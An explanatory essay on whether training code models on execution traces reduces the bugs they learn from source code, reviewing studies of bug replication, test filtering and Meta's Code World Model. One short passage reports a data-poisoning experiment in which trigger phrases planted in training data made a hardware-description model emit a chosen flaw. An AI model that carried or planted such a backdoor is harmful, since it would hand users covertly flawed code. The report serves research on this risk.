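# Does training code models on program execution reduce the bugs they learn?

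## What a learned bug is and how execution can enter training

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It learns to do this mainly from very large collections of source code and the accompanying comments and task descriptions. Much of that code contains bugs, and some of the descriptions do not match the code. All of this is static source, meaning text with no record of what the code does when run, so developers have begun to add information from running programs to the training data. It is an open question whether this makes a model less likely to learn the errors in its data or only makes it better at programming tasks in general.

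### Stages of training

Training usually starts with pre-training, in which a developer adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex, an early code model, by taking models from the GPT-3 family, which had learned from general text, and training them further on 100 billion tokens of Python from GitHub. The raw files came from 54 million public repositories and totaled 179 GB. Filters cut this to 159 GB by removing files that looked auto-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, regardless of whether the code worked.

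Many developers now add a second stage, called mid-training. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as a bridging stage that strengthens chosen skills such as mathematics and coding. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully selected set of text, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

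The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. For Codex, the examples were correctly implemented standalone functions, and the training objective included only the tokens of the solution, not those of the task description. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer's software scores them. For code, the score usually depends on whether the program passes tests.

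### A function that fails at zero

The Python function below has a one-line description (a docstring) and a bug.

```python
def tail(items, n):
    """Return the last n items of a list."""
    return items[-n:]
```

A negative index in Python counts back from the end of a list, so `items[-2:]` means everything from the second-to-last item on. With the list `[4, 7, 9]` and n = 2, the function correctly returns `[7, 9]`. With n = 0 it should return an empty list, but `items[-0:]` is the same as `items[0:]`, so it returns the whole list.

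Word Aligned's *Negative Sequence Indices in Python* (2016) uses nearly the same function to demonstrate the failure. Python's documentation notes that "-0 is still 0", and the documentation for datatable, a Python library for tables, describes its `tail` method as equivalent to such a slice except when n is 0. The bug is still easy to write because the slice works for every positive n. A Quansight Labs guide to slicing attributes subtle bugs of this kind to a discontinuity in negative indexing. As n falls from 3 to 1, the result shrinks by one item at a time, but at 0 it becomes the full list.

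A correct version is `items[max(len(items) - n, 0):]`. The more obvious fix, `items[len(items) - n:]`, works when n is zero but fails when n exceeds the length of the list. For example, if the list has three items and n is five, it returns two items instead of all three.

The original function and its docstring together form a mislabelled example, meaning a training pair whose description, comment or pass/fail label does not match what the code does. During pre-training the model has to predict the body of the function from the lines above it. The objective penalises it by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, across the training data, 70 files continue a docstring like this one with a correct body and 30 with `items[-n:]`. If the model gives the buggy body probability *b* and the correct one 1 − *b*, its average penalty is

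−0.3 log *b* − 0.7 log(1 − *b*),

which is smallest at *b* = 0.3. A model that never predicted the bug would pay an unbounded penalty on the 30 files that contain it. The objective rewards matching the proportions in the data, and correctness has no place in the formula. How often the bug then turns up in use also depends on how the user draws answers from the model. Always taking the likeliest continuation would suppress a bug that 30% of files contain and would produce a bug that 70% of files contain every time.

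Running the function adds facts that aren't in the source text. An execution trace is a record of a program run, usually each executed line with the values of the variables after it. For n = 0, the trace shows that `items` is `[4, 7, 9]` and `n` is 0 on entry, that the line `return items[-n:]` executes, and that the function returns `[4, 7, 9]`. A model that learns to predict this trace has learned something true about how the slice behaves. But the trace doesn't show that the returned value is wrong. That requires a comparison with the docstring, and a trace with n = 2 shows no sign of the bug.

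A unit test does carry a verdict. It is a small piece of code that calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Everything hangs on the choice of input:

| Call | Expected from the docstring | Returned | Effect if failing functions are removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `tail([4, 7, 9], 2)` | `[7, 9]` | `[7, 9]` | function stays in the data |
| `tail([4, 7, 9], 0)` | `[]` | `[4, 7, 9]` | function leaves the data |

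If the test suite contains only the first call, the function is a false positive, meaning a wrong program that passes the tests. The expected value in a test can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues made some of their unit tests by running the test suites of open-source projects and recording the inputs and outputs of functions. If one of those runs had called `tail` with n = 0, the recorded output would have been the full list, so the buggy function would have passed the resulting test and the repaired function would have failed it.

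### Learned bugs and other errors

A learned bug is an error in generated code that the model produces because similar errors were in its training data. Many errors have other causes. Chen and colleagues gave Codex descriptions that chained together simple string operations, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. Such failures can happen without similar bugs in the training data, because the task is longer than the model can handle. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) classifies 20.77% of faulty outputs as misinterpretations of the prompt, which also don't require faulty code in the training data.

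The output alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Chen and colleagues proposed asking whether a model that wrote a wrong program could have written the correct one. To test this, they put three solved examples before each test problem, with solutions that were either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, inability cannot explain the difference. The researchers thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had confused the model by being unusual, because such mistakes are common on GitHub.

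That experiment shows a model continuing bugs in its prompt. Tracing an error to the training data also requires knowing what the data contained. A similar check for `tail` is easy to run. If a model correctly predicts that `items[-0:]` is the whole list but still writes `items[-n:]` under that docstring, habit explains the error better than ignorance of Python does.

### Pass rate and bug reproduction rate

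The usual score for a code model is pass@1, the share of tasks solved by a single generated program, as judged by the benchmark's tests. Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems with 7.7 tests each on average. To reduce noise they drew *n* programs per problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes as

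pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over problems, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For *k* = 1 this reduces to *c*/*n*.

The bug reproduction rate is a separate measure of how often a model's output matches a known buggy version of the code. Suppose a benchmark includes the `tail` task and tests it only with n = 2. A model that writes `items[-n:]` every time then has both a pass@1 and a bug reproduction rate of 100% on that task. A model can also lower its bug reproduction rate without solving any more tasks if it replaces the known bug with a new one.

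*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how often seven models reproduce known bugs. It used 546 real defects from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java projects with their later fixes. Each model was given the code up to the faulty line, and the line it wrote next was compared with both the buggy and the fixed version. GPT-4o matched the fixed line exactly in 27.66% of cases and the buggy line exactly in 27.84%, both the highest shares among the seven models. Its exact copies of buggy lines made up 82.61% of its completions that were classed as buggy. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) used a similar count for one-statement errors.

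Exact text matching can miss a bug that is written differently. The line `items[-n:len(items)]` has the same fault at zero as the original, but its text doesn't match. Guo and colleagues partly address this with a separate category for near matches. A better check would run the generated function and the known buggy one on the input that triggers the bug and compare how they fail. Neither method rules out coincidence, because a model can make the same mistake as the original programmer without having seen that programmer's code.

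### Where execution can enter

There are four places in training where a developer can use the results of running code.

- As text to predict. The developer runs programs, writes out the traces and trains the model on them as on any other text. The Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, did this during mid-training, on the view that a model must learn what code does as well as what it looks like. For `tail` with n = 0, the model has to predict the returned list.
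- As a filter. The developer runs tests on the training programs and deletes those that fail, which leaves a test-filtered corpus. `tail` disappears from it if some test uses n = 0 and otherwise stays, unaltered.
- As a label. Passing and failing programs both remain, and the training method makes use of the difference between them, for instance by raising the probability of the passing program relative to the failing one. `tail` can then serve as the failing partner of its own repaired version.
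- As a reward. In reinforcement learning from tests, the model writes programs and earns a reward when they pass. If the tests use only n = 2, a model that writes `items[-n:]` earns the full reward, and training strengthens the habit.

Rewards are one form of execution feedback, a term for any training signal obtained by running the model's own code, error messages included.

### Evidence that would settle the question

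The claim under test is that adding execution to training lowers the rate at which a model reproduces bugs from its training data, compared with an equal amount of training on static source alone. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, with execution as the only difference. This is difficult because each use of execution tends to change other properties of the data.

Filtering shrinks a corpus and adding traces lengthens it, so the comparison must control for size. A model trained on filtered code should be compared with one trained on a random sample of the same size, and a model trained on traces with one trained on an equal number of tokens of ordinary code. The mix of problems also changes, because programs that pass their tests come disproportionately from easy problems, and problems with good tests are already unrepresentative. When Chen and colleagues prepared their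 fine-tuning problems, they let Codex attempt each one 100 times and discarded those it never solved as either ambiguous or too difficult. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it also changes the difficulty of the problem set.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that fine-tuning on correctly implemented functions raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 28.8% to 37.7%. But the fine-tuning also gave the model more practice on standalone functions laid out like the benchmark's tasks, and its stated purpose was to close that gap in format. These two scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the functions being correct. A comparison with a third model, fine-tuned on buggy solutions to the same problems, would have shown this.

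The trial also has to report both the pass rate and the bug reproduction rate, using tests that include the triggering inputs. If only the pass rate improved, the model would be more capable but would still reproduce learned bugs at the same rate. In the cleanest design, the experimenter inserts buggy functions like `tail` into the corpus at a known frequency, trains models with and without execution, and counts how often each model writes them. The experimenter should take measurements after the stage that changed and again after the final stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports a case in which one reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the Qwen models but failed on Llama, and attributes the difference to their mid-training data, so an effect of traces could stay hidden until later training.

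Few published experiments come close to this standard. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on data quality and generated code in *Bridging Generation and Training*. They found that few studies isolate a single property of the data while holding the model and the conditions of use constant. They also say that nobody can reliably trace a model's output back to its source when the developers keep the training data secret.

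## How models absorb bugs from source code

In 2021, Codex wrote worse code when given buggy examples, an early sign that code models reproduce other people's mistakes. Chen and colleagues interpreted this as unwanted imitation. A model trained to predict the next token continues a file in the style it started in, whatever the user wants.

### Finishing a function that already has a bug

Two years later Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, moved the bug into the function that the model had to finish. They took reference solutions from HumanEval, replaced one operator with its opposite, and cut the function off at a later line. They ran each altered program and kept only those that failed a test, which left 1,896 unfinished functions. One of them should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero:

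```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op    # the reference solution has +=
```

The usual next step is to return `True` once `balance < 0`. With the flipped sign, that check reports an overdraft after deposits of 1 and 2. Testing for `balance > 0` instead would make the function correct. CodeGen-2B, one of the models in the study, changed its continuation in response to the flipped sign, but the finished function still failed on those two deposits.

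Across four models, pass@1 was 41.1% to 54.9% when the beginning of the function was correct, and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained the altered operator. Given only the task description and function header, the same models scored 3.9% to 9.3%. Dinh and colleagues repeated the test with real mistakes, using the first half of rejected contest submissions and of the same users' later accepted versions. Pass@1 was 24.1% to 37.8% with the accepted code and 1.2% to 4.3% with the rejected code.

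The collapse results partly from the task's design, because the researchers chose edits that make a formerly correct continuation fail, and the model cannot go back and fix the faulty line as a programmer would. The comparison with starting from no code is more informative, because it shows that a tool that discarded the user's draft would have done better than one that continued it.

These scores are weak evidence of learned bugs, however. When Dinh and colleagues inspected CodeGen-2B's failures, the most common pattern, found in 90% of instances, was that the model's usual continuations were the same as for the correct code. It mostly continued as if the sign were right, applying a correct habit where it no longer worked. Codex in 2021, by contrast, tended to match the quality of buggy examples.

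Running a separate repair model on the finished programs raised pass@1 on the altered functions to between 22.5% and 25.2%, but it also lowered CodeGen-2B's score on correct beginnings from 54.9% to 27.7%. Another possible remedy is training on buggy beginnings, which is a form of learning from failing programs.

### Exact copies of old bugs

In the abstract of their Defects4J study, Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical bug. Totals from the results table give a somewhat lower figure. Across the seven models, 415 of 1,043 buggy completions (39.8%) were exact copies, and the average of the models' individual shares is 36.7%. Those shares vary widely, from 15.00% for Gemma-7B to 82.61% for GPT-4o.

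The bug rate depends on which completions are included in the total. A completion counted as buggy if its text was closer to the bug than to the fix, on a score that averages two measures of string similarity. Lines scoring below 0.4 against both versions went into a separate category for unrelated text. This category held 34% of GPT-4o's completions and 61% of StarCoder2's. Out of all 3,822 completions, about 11% were exact copies of the historical bug. The researchers didn't run any of the code, so some lines counted as buggy may have worked. Ten volunteers agreed with the automatic classification in 251 of 300 cases.

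As a control, Guo and colleagues gave the models ordinary lines, matched for structure and mostly from the same files. GPT-4 reproduced 29.85% of the ordinary lines exactly but only 12.27% of the fixed versions of buggy lines. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 45.42% and 22.89%. Lines that programmers got wrong are therefore harder for models too, which would be expected whether or not the models had seen the original bugs.

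Testing models on newer bugs helps to show how much of their copying comes from memory. Defects4J is old and widely copied, and GPT-4o reproduced either the buggy or the fixed line exactly in 55.5% of cases, which suggests that it had memorised parts of those projects. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on ConDefects, a set of faulty contest programs from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models are less likely to have seen. The share of GPT-4o's buggy completions that were exact copies fell from 82.61% to 20.6% (117 of 567). Gemma-7B's share changed little, from 15.00% to 19.4%. Contest programs differ from library code in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but much of GPT-4o's 82.61% probably reflects memory of particular projects. The exact copies that remained on ConDefects may include mistakes that models and programmers make independently.

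Two obvious remedies did not help much. Generating several completions and choosing the one most similar to the others still left about half of the classifiable lines buggy. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, copied the historical bug in 36.52% of its buggy completions.

### Checking which version the model had seen

Guo and colleagues did not check whether the bugs were in the training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) centers on that check. The check requires public training data, which only two of the 50 top performers on one coding leaderboard had. Both were versions of StarCoder2, which was trained on Stack v2, a 68 TB corpus with much out-of-date data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an audit by Jahanshahi and Mockus, which found that 17% of the files are copies for which a newer version exists, and that about 17% of those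 newer versions are bug fixes. Roughly 3% of the files therefore have a known later fix, not counting bugs that nobody has found.

The study used 16,899 pairs of one-statement Java bugs and their fixes, from the collection that Jesse and colleagues used in 2023. In that earlier work, a model was almost twice as likely to write the bug as the fix. The new study examined whether that likelihood depended on which version was in the model's training data.

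Searching 68 TB of text for every pair would be slow, so the researchers used Data Portraits, a 90 GB index of the corpus. The index divides each file into consecutive 50-character stretches, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stores a fingerprint of each. Any query of at least 99 characters contains a complete fingerprinted stretch (50 + 50 − 1 = 99). The researchers padded shorter lines to 99 characters with code from both sides, and they counted a version as seen if its match score reached 90%. The index gives a false alarm about 0.1% of the time.

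Padding introduces a different error. A match can cover only the context that the buggy and fixed versions share and miss the one character that distinguishes them, so both versions are counted as seen. The "both" group below may therefore include some pairs for which the corpus contained only one version.

| Version in Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Mean commits before the fix | Fix scores higher on lowest token probability | Fix scores higher on geometric mean |
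| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 | 76% | 57% |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 | 73% | 51% |
| Bug only | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 | 78% | 44% |
| Fix only | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 | 68% | 62% |

The last two columns are for StarCoder2-7B. The study also covered StarCoder2-3B and StarCoder2-15B, as well as Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, which were trained on Stack v2 and other data.

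For the generation test, each model received up to 2,048 tokens of the code before the line and wrote five continuations. The researchers counted exact matches with the bug and with the fix. In every exposure group, all the models matched bugs substantially more often than fixes. Models matched the bug but not the fix most often when only the bug was in the corpus, and least often when neither version was. Exposure to the fix had a much weaker effect, raising matches with the fix modestly for StarCoder2 and hardly at all for SmolLM3.

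Bug matches outnumbered fix matches even among pairs where the corpus contained neither version, so copying that exact text can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for learned bugs is the difference between the groups, particularly the rise in bug matches when the corpus contained only the bug. However, the pairs were not randomly assigned to the groups. Bugs in the bug-only group had survived 14,152 commits on average, more than twice the overall mean of 6,169. A bug that lasts that long has had more time to enter a corpus, and it is probably also harder to notice, which could make a model more likely to write it regardless of exposure.

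Model size made little difference among the three StarCoder2 models, but in the Codex experiment, buggy examples did more harm to larger models. Both results can be right because the first concerns exposure to bugs in training and the second concerns exposure in the prompt.

### Why the probabilities point the other way

Another result from the same study seems to contradict the generation test. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave each model the buggy and fixed versions of every line and recorded the probability of each token. For StarCoder2-7B, the least likely token in the fix was more probable than the least likely token in the bug in 68% to 78% of pairs, regardless of what the model had seen. They interpret this to mean that the model has learned that the fix should be more probable, but sampling can still produce the bug.

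A simpler explanation is that the probability of a model sampling a line is the product of the line's token probabilities, not the lowest of them. Suppose the three tokens of a buggy line have probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and those of the fix have 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The fix has the higher minimum, but the product is 0.081 for the bug and 0.050 for the fix, so the model will write the bug more often.

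The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* token probabilities, is closer to what happens in generation. It also varies with which version was in the corpus, favoring the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix was there and in 44% when only the bug was. But unlike generation, it corrects for length. Fixes tend to be longer than the bugs they replace, and each extra token lowers the line's probability. At a geometric mean of 0.8, a line of eight tokens has a probability of 0.17 and a line of ten tokens 0.11. This may partly explain why generated lines matched bugs more often even when neither version was in the corpus, although the geometric mean slightly favored fixes in that group.

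The two tests also weight the pairs differently. The preference test counts all pairs equally, including those in which the model would almost never write either line. Exact matches in the generation test come mainly from pairs in which one version is very likely. If those likely lines are mostly bugs, the model will write more bugs than fixes even though it prefers the fix in most pairs. The generation test is the better guide for estimating a bug reproduction rate because it counts what a user would receive.

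Another reason to doubt that the lowest token probability measures learned correctness is that it favored the fix more often when only the bug had been in the corpus (78%) than when only the fix had been (68%). Learning from the fix would produce the reverse. Length could also explain this difference, because a longer line has more chances to contain an unlikely token, and the fix was the longer line in 59% of the fix-only pairs and 48% of the bug-only pairs.

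Some of the reported numbers cannot be right. Perplexity, another score in the study, is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, so the two must rank every pair the same way. But for Mellum-4B in the bug-only group, the paper reports that the fix scores better on perplexity in 58% of pairs and on the geometric mean in 47%. The StarCoder2-7B figures do not have this problem.

The version of the code in the corpus mattered more for some bugs than for others. Where the fix changed a number, Mellum-4B's geometric mean favored the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31 when the corpus held only the fix. When the corpus held only the bug, it favored the bug in 102 pairs and the fix in 56. The surrounding code gives no obvious clue to the right number, so it makes sense that a model would rely on what it had seen. Where the fix changed a binary operator, the fix was favored in more pairs than the bug whichever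 version the corpus held. For unary operators, such as a minus sign or a "not", the bug was favored in 18 pairs and the fix in 5 even when the corpus held only the fix.

### Only bugs that someone fixed

Every pair in the Java dataset comes from a bug that a programmer committed to the repository and someone later fixed. The finding that models write bugs more often than fixes therefore applies to places where a programmer has already made a mistake, and it doesn't measure the models' error rate on code in general. Suppose programmers write 1,000 lines and get 990 of them right, and a model always writes exactly what the programmer wrote. The model is right 99% of the time, but the benchmark contains only the other ten lines, where the model reproduces the bug every time.

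The setup also favors the bug. The programmer who wrote it had the same preceding code that the model gets, while the person who fixed it may also have had a bug report, a failing run or a changed requirement. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that the preceding lines may allow several valid continuations, and that these bugs were natural enough to get past testing, and perhaps code review, so a model of natural code will tend to assign them a high probability. A model could therefore score badly here without having learned any bugs from its training files.

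Selection also leaves out bugs that nobody has found and many that programmers corrected within a few commits. It probably also explains why fixes were more common than bugs in the corpus, because every snapshot and fork made after a correction contains the fixed line. So the 14% and 7% in the table do not mean that training data contain twice as much correct code as buggy code.

This objection weakens the comparison between exposure groups less than it does the raw rates, because all four groups went through the same selection. The objection about long-lived bugs still applies to the comparison. Based on this study, exposure to a particular bug probably raises the chance that a model will reproduce it, but the size of the effect for an ordinary bug is still unknown.

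### Vulnerable code in the prompt

A more recent experiment casts doubt on how far the 2021 result applies to current models. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired 200 C and C++ functions that had known security vulnerabilities with their patched versions. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given either the vulnerable or the patched function, with the same instructions in both cases, and wrote new code. Other versions of the prompt asked the models to do anything from loosely following the example's style to copying its pattern exactly.

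Models that saw the vulnerable version of an example in the prompt produced vulnerable code only 1.0% to 5.5% more often, and no difference was statistically significant (p > 0.31). The baseline rate was high, at about 45%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the vulnerabilities come from patterns the models had already learned, and that one example in the prompt does not strengthen or weaken those patterns.

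The null result is open to doubt. On average, each model reproduced 47.8 vulnerabilities after the vulnerable function but not after the patched one, and 31.2 after the patched function but not after the vulnerable one. The paper describes this as symmetrical, but the difference is in the direction expected if models imitate vulnerable code. The analysis used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two conditions as unrelated samples, although every vulnerable function was paired with its patched version. A paired test would have been more sensitive. The method section also suggests that a prompted language model labelled the outputs, and labelling errors tend to hide real differences.

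The Codex result and this one may differ because Codex saw three buggy examples and had learned mainly to continue text, while the newer models saw one and had further training to follow instructions. Both experiments test the effect of the prompt. A model can avoid copying a bad example in its prompt and still write vulnerabilities it learned from many training files, and the 45% baseline is consistent with that.

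Flawed output can increase after fine-tuning even when the new training data contains no flawed code, so an increase alone doesn't prove that a model learned the flaws from that data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on online comments that contained no code. The rate of security warnings in the models' Python code rose by 16% in relative terms after training on harmless comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, while the pass rate held steady or improved.

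### Comments that do not match the code

Bugs in the code itself are only one way for source files to mislead a model. Suppose a project used to store a timeout as 5 seconds and then switched to milliseconds, and the developer updated the function and all its callers but forgot the docstring:

```python
def timeout():
    """Return the timeout in seconds."""
    return 5000
```

The function works as the rest of the project expects, so there is no bug to fix. As training data, however, it is mislabelled, because it pairs the word "seconds" with a value in milliseconds. A model that learns this pairing could write code that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 for a user who wants seconds. Running the function returns 5000, which is what the callers expect but not what the docstring describes, so the result alone doesn't show whether the function is correct. Such errors can stay in a repository for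 years because tests can still pass when a comment is out of date.

It is not well established how often comments in training data contradict the code. In a review of 114 papers, He and colleagues group such comments with vague, malformed and irrelevant descriptions. Eleven of the papers link problems of this kind to the quality of generated code, but the review gives no overall rate for comments that are wrong.

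The evidence on training is mixed. In one study, described by He and colleagues, rewriting descriptions improved scores for generating code from text. But the rewriting changed both who wrote the comments and how well they matched the code, so the gain could have come from a more uniform style. DataRecipe, a method for redesigning training sets, improved every model when all its changes were applied together. The effects of correcting the match between description and code as a separate step varied by model and benchmark and were not statistically significant overall. Filtering out poor comments with CIDRe, a scoring method, helped in most but not all combinations of model and programming language.

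The clearest result comes from a study that paired Java methods with unit tests to train a model that writes tests. Some of the tests were unrelated to their paired methods, and a breakdown of the cleaning steps linked these irrelevant pairs to generated tests that compiled less often and covered less of the code. For all this work, the review lists only general quality scores. A bug reproduction rate for comments would require measuring how often a model repeats a particular wrong description, which those scores do not include.

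### What the causal evidence amounts to

He and colleagues searched for papers up to the end of 2025, with a few additions from early 2026, and sorted the reported links between training data and generated code into 12 groups. Fourteen papers connect incorrect, incomplete or obsolete training code with incorrect output, and ten connect vulnerable training code with vulnerable output. He and colleagues warn that these counts show where researchers have looked, not how strong the effects are. The studies' tasks and measures differ too much to combine the results into a single estimate, and studies in which cleaning the data made no difference may be less likely to be published.

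Much of the evidence comes from finding the same patterns in training code and in models' output. One study found outdated library calls in both public repositories and models' completions. This is more specific than a general link between bad data and bad code, because a retired function name is easy to recognise in both places. But a model could also use an old call because its training data ended before the replacement became common. In that case, deleting the old examples would not give the model examples of the replacement.

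Experiments that change the training data are rarer and more informative. In one, removing examples with syntax errors reduced invalid output from 7.13% to 6.68%, a small but detectable effect. In another, removing samples that failed to compile led the model to write more correct code, with the model design, number of training tokens, other data and training settings held fixed. Both results are causal, but they only concern visibly broken code. The `tail` function from the earlier example parses and runs, so neither filter would remove it. Removing insecure or badly written code is a different kind of cleaning, with separate evidence.

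The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers added malicious examples to the training data of a model that writes hardware descriptions. Each example contained a trigger phrase, and when the phrase later appeared in a prompt, the model produced the planted flaw. This shows that a model can learn a specific defect from its training data and reproduce it. But an attacker chooses a distinctive trigger and pairs it consistently with the flaw, while ordinary bugs are scattered among correct versions of the same code. The review describes no comparable experiment with everyday mistakes such as `items[-n:]`.

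## Training models to predict what programs do when run

A developer can leave buggy code and outdated comments in the training data and also train the model to predict execution traces, hoping that a model that understands what programs do will write better ones.

### Recording a trace

A tracer is a program that records what another program does as it runs. Python's built-in hook for this, `sys.settrace`, notifies the tracer whenever execution enters a function, reaches a new line or returns. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues used it to trace about 300,000 Python functions in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (2025). Functions collected from existing code rarely come with inputs, so the researchers had a language model write some and produced more by fuzzing, which generates varied inputs automatically. This gave them over 1.5 million runs. Nobody had to work out the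 correct results, because a trace records whatever happens.

The function below has a misplaced `return`:

```python
def longest(words):
    """Return the longest word in a list."""
    best = ""
    for w in words:
        if len(w) > len(best):
            best = w
        return best
```

The last line sits one level too far to the right, so the loop ends after the first word. For `["fig", "plum"]` the function returns "fig" instead of "plum". Its trace has seven steps:

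| Event | New or changed variables | Source line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call | `words` = `['fig', 'plum']` | `def longest(words):` |
| Line | none | `best = ""` |
| Line | `best` = `''` | `for w in words:` |
| Line | `w` = `'fig'` | `if len(w) > len(best):` |
| Line | none | `best = w` |
| Line | `best` = `'fig'` | `return best` |
| Return | returned value: `'fig'` | `return best` |

Meta uses essentially this layout for Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model described in *CWM*. Each line event pairs the variables just before a line runs with the line itself. Two dots replace unchanged variables to save space, and special tokens mark the type of event and the boundaries between steps. In training, the model is given the source code, with a comment showing where the run starts, and then predicts the trace one token at a time, with the same loss as for any other text. To get the sixth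 row right, it has to predict that `return best` comes next and that the loop doesn't go on to "plum".

*Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared several other layouts. NExT writes the values as comments beside each line of code, and SemCoder describes the run in ordinary English. CodeExecutor lists the variables after every line, separately from the code. Concise, the researchers' own variant, leaves out the variables that didn't change.

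The layout of the trace matters most for long runs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested their layouts on CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions for which a model predicts the output from the input, or an input from the output. Llama 3.1 8B was right 49.3% of the time when trained to give the output directly and 78.7% when trained to write out the trace first, or 79.7% if the trace listed only changed variables. A "dynamic" layout, in which the model is given only the current state and predicts the next one, reached 73.3%. But on one run of a binary counter, the dynamic version made 14,055 correct predictions in a row, far more steps than the other layouts could handle.

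### Why a buggy program gives a true trace

The docstring of `longest` describes something the code doesn't do, so pairing the code with its docstring gives a mislabelled example, while pairing it with its trace gives a correct one. The right prediction for this input is "fig", and a model that predicts "plum" is wrong about how Python runs the code.

The main attraction of traces as a remedy for bad data is that the developer doesn't need to know which programs have bugs, which nobody knows in a large corpus. Filtering programs with tests requires an input that triggers the bug and a correct expected value, while tracing requires only an input. Buggy programs may even be useful for training. The traces of `longest` and its corrected version differ because of one indentation, so together they clearly show what indentation does.

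However, a trace is accurate only about what the tracer records. Meta's tracer ignores global variables and effects outside the program, so a function that writes to the wrong file can have the same trace as one that writes to the right file. Translating traces into English makes them less reliable. Meta had another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite traces as explanations and discarded those with the wrong final output, but an explanation can get an intermediate step wrong and still reach the right output. *CWM* also lists as an advantage that explanations can describe the purpose of an operation, such as preserving the structure of a heap. In a buggy program, the operation may not do what the explanation says.

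### Knowing what code does and choosing what to write

When a user asks for a function that returns the longest word in a list, the model has to choose which version to write, and training on traces doesn't teach it which to choose. Suppose again that 30% of the files with the docstring contain the bug, here the misplaced `return`. As with `tail`, the penalty for predicting the function is smallest when the model writes the bug 30% of the time. Training on traces adds a separate term to the penalty, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gives to the correct trace when it sees the code and the input. This term is smallest at *q* = 1, however often the model writes the bug. A model can therefore get the best possible score by predicting exactly what the misplaced `return` does and still writing it 30% of the time.

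Training on traces could even make the model write the bug more often. If the developer trains the model to predict the source code at the start of each trace, every traced copy of a buggy function further trains the model to write the bug. The executed lines inside the trace have less effect, because the model can copy them from the source code above.

This calculation treats the two skills as separate, but in a real model they share the same parameters. Learning to follow a loop could change how the model represents loops when it writes them, making it more sensitive to a mismatch between a docstring and the code below it. A model that reasons before it answers could also work through what its draft would do when run and notice the wrong result. Meta's premise is that learning what programs mean should help with writing them as well as with testing and debugging. Testing that premise requires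 measuring the code models write as well as how well they predict.

### Earlier models trained on traces

In 2021, Nye and colleagues found that models predicted a function's output better if they first wrote out the state after each line, in what they called a scratchpad. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) reports that CodeExecutor, a 2023 model, was trained on line-by-line traces of many program variants, made by applying small mutations to existing programs.

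*Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization* (Di Menna, Traini and colleagues, 2025) describes three other systems. TRACED learned to predict variable states and which lines ran, and it became better at detecting duplicate code and vulnerabilities. NExT trained Google's PaLM 2 to reason about the execution trace of a faulty program, which considerably raised the share of programs it repaired. SemCoder, with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to explain execution in words and was competitive with the much larger GPT-3.5-turbo at writing code.

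These results encouraged larger efforts, but most of the results concern tasks in which the model already has a program to examine. For example, NExT's result shows that a model can use a trace it is given.

### Code World Model

Meta's project is the largest in this line of work. It began with over 35,000 software repositories that Meta had packaged so that their code would run. The training data in *CWM* came from several sources:

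- Standalone functions. Meta traced more than 120 million Python functions, with inputs from fuzzing and from Llama 3 70B.
- Contest programs. Llama 3.1 70B wrote solutions to programming problems, and Meta kept a balance of correct and incorrect ones, 262,000 in all. After it dropped traces with more than 10,000 line events or over 1 MB of data, 33,000 programs and 70,000 traces remained.
- Repositories. Meta traced the unit tests of more than 21,000 repositories, including some older versions, for a total of about 70,000 commits.
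- Explanations. Qwen3-32B turned traces into 75 million English descriptions of standalone functions and 110,000 of contest programs.
- Agent sessions. Language models worked on 3 million software tasks by viewing files, editing them and running commands.

The balance between correct and wrong contest solutions follows from the argument about true traces. If a wrong program teaches execution as well as a correct one, there is no reason to remove it, and a model that has to predict the behavior of wrong programs should see some in training. The limit on length may have removed more wrong programs than correct ones, because programs that loop for too long are more likely to be wrong.

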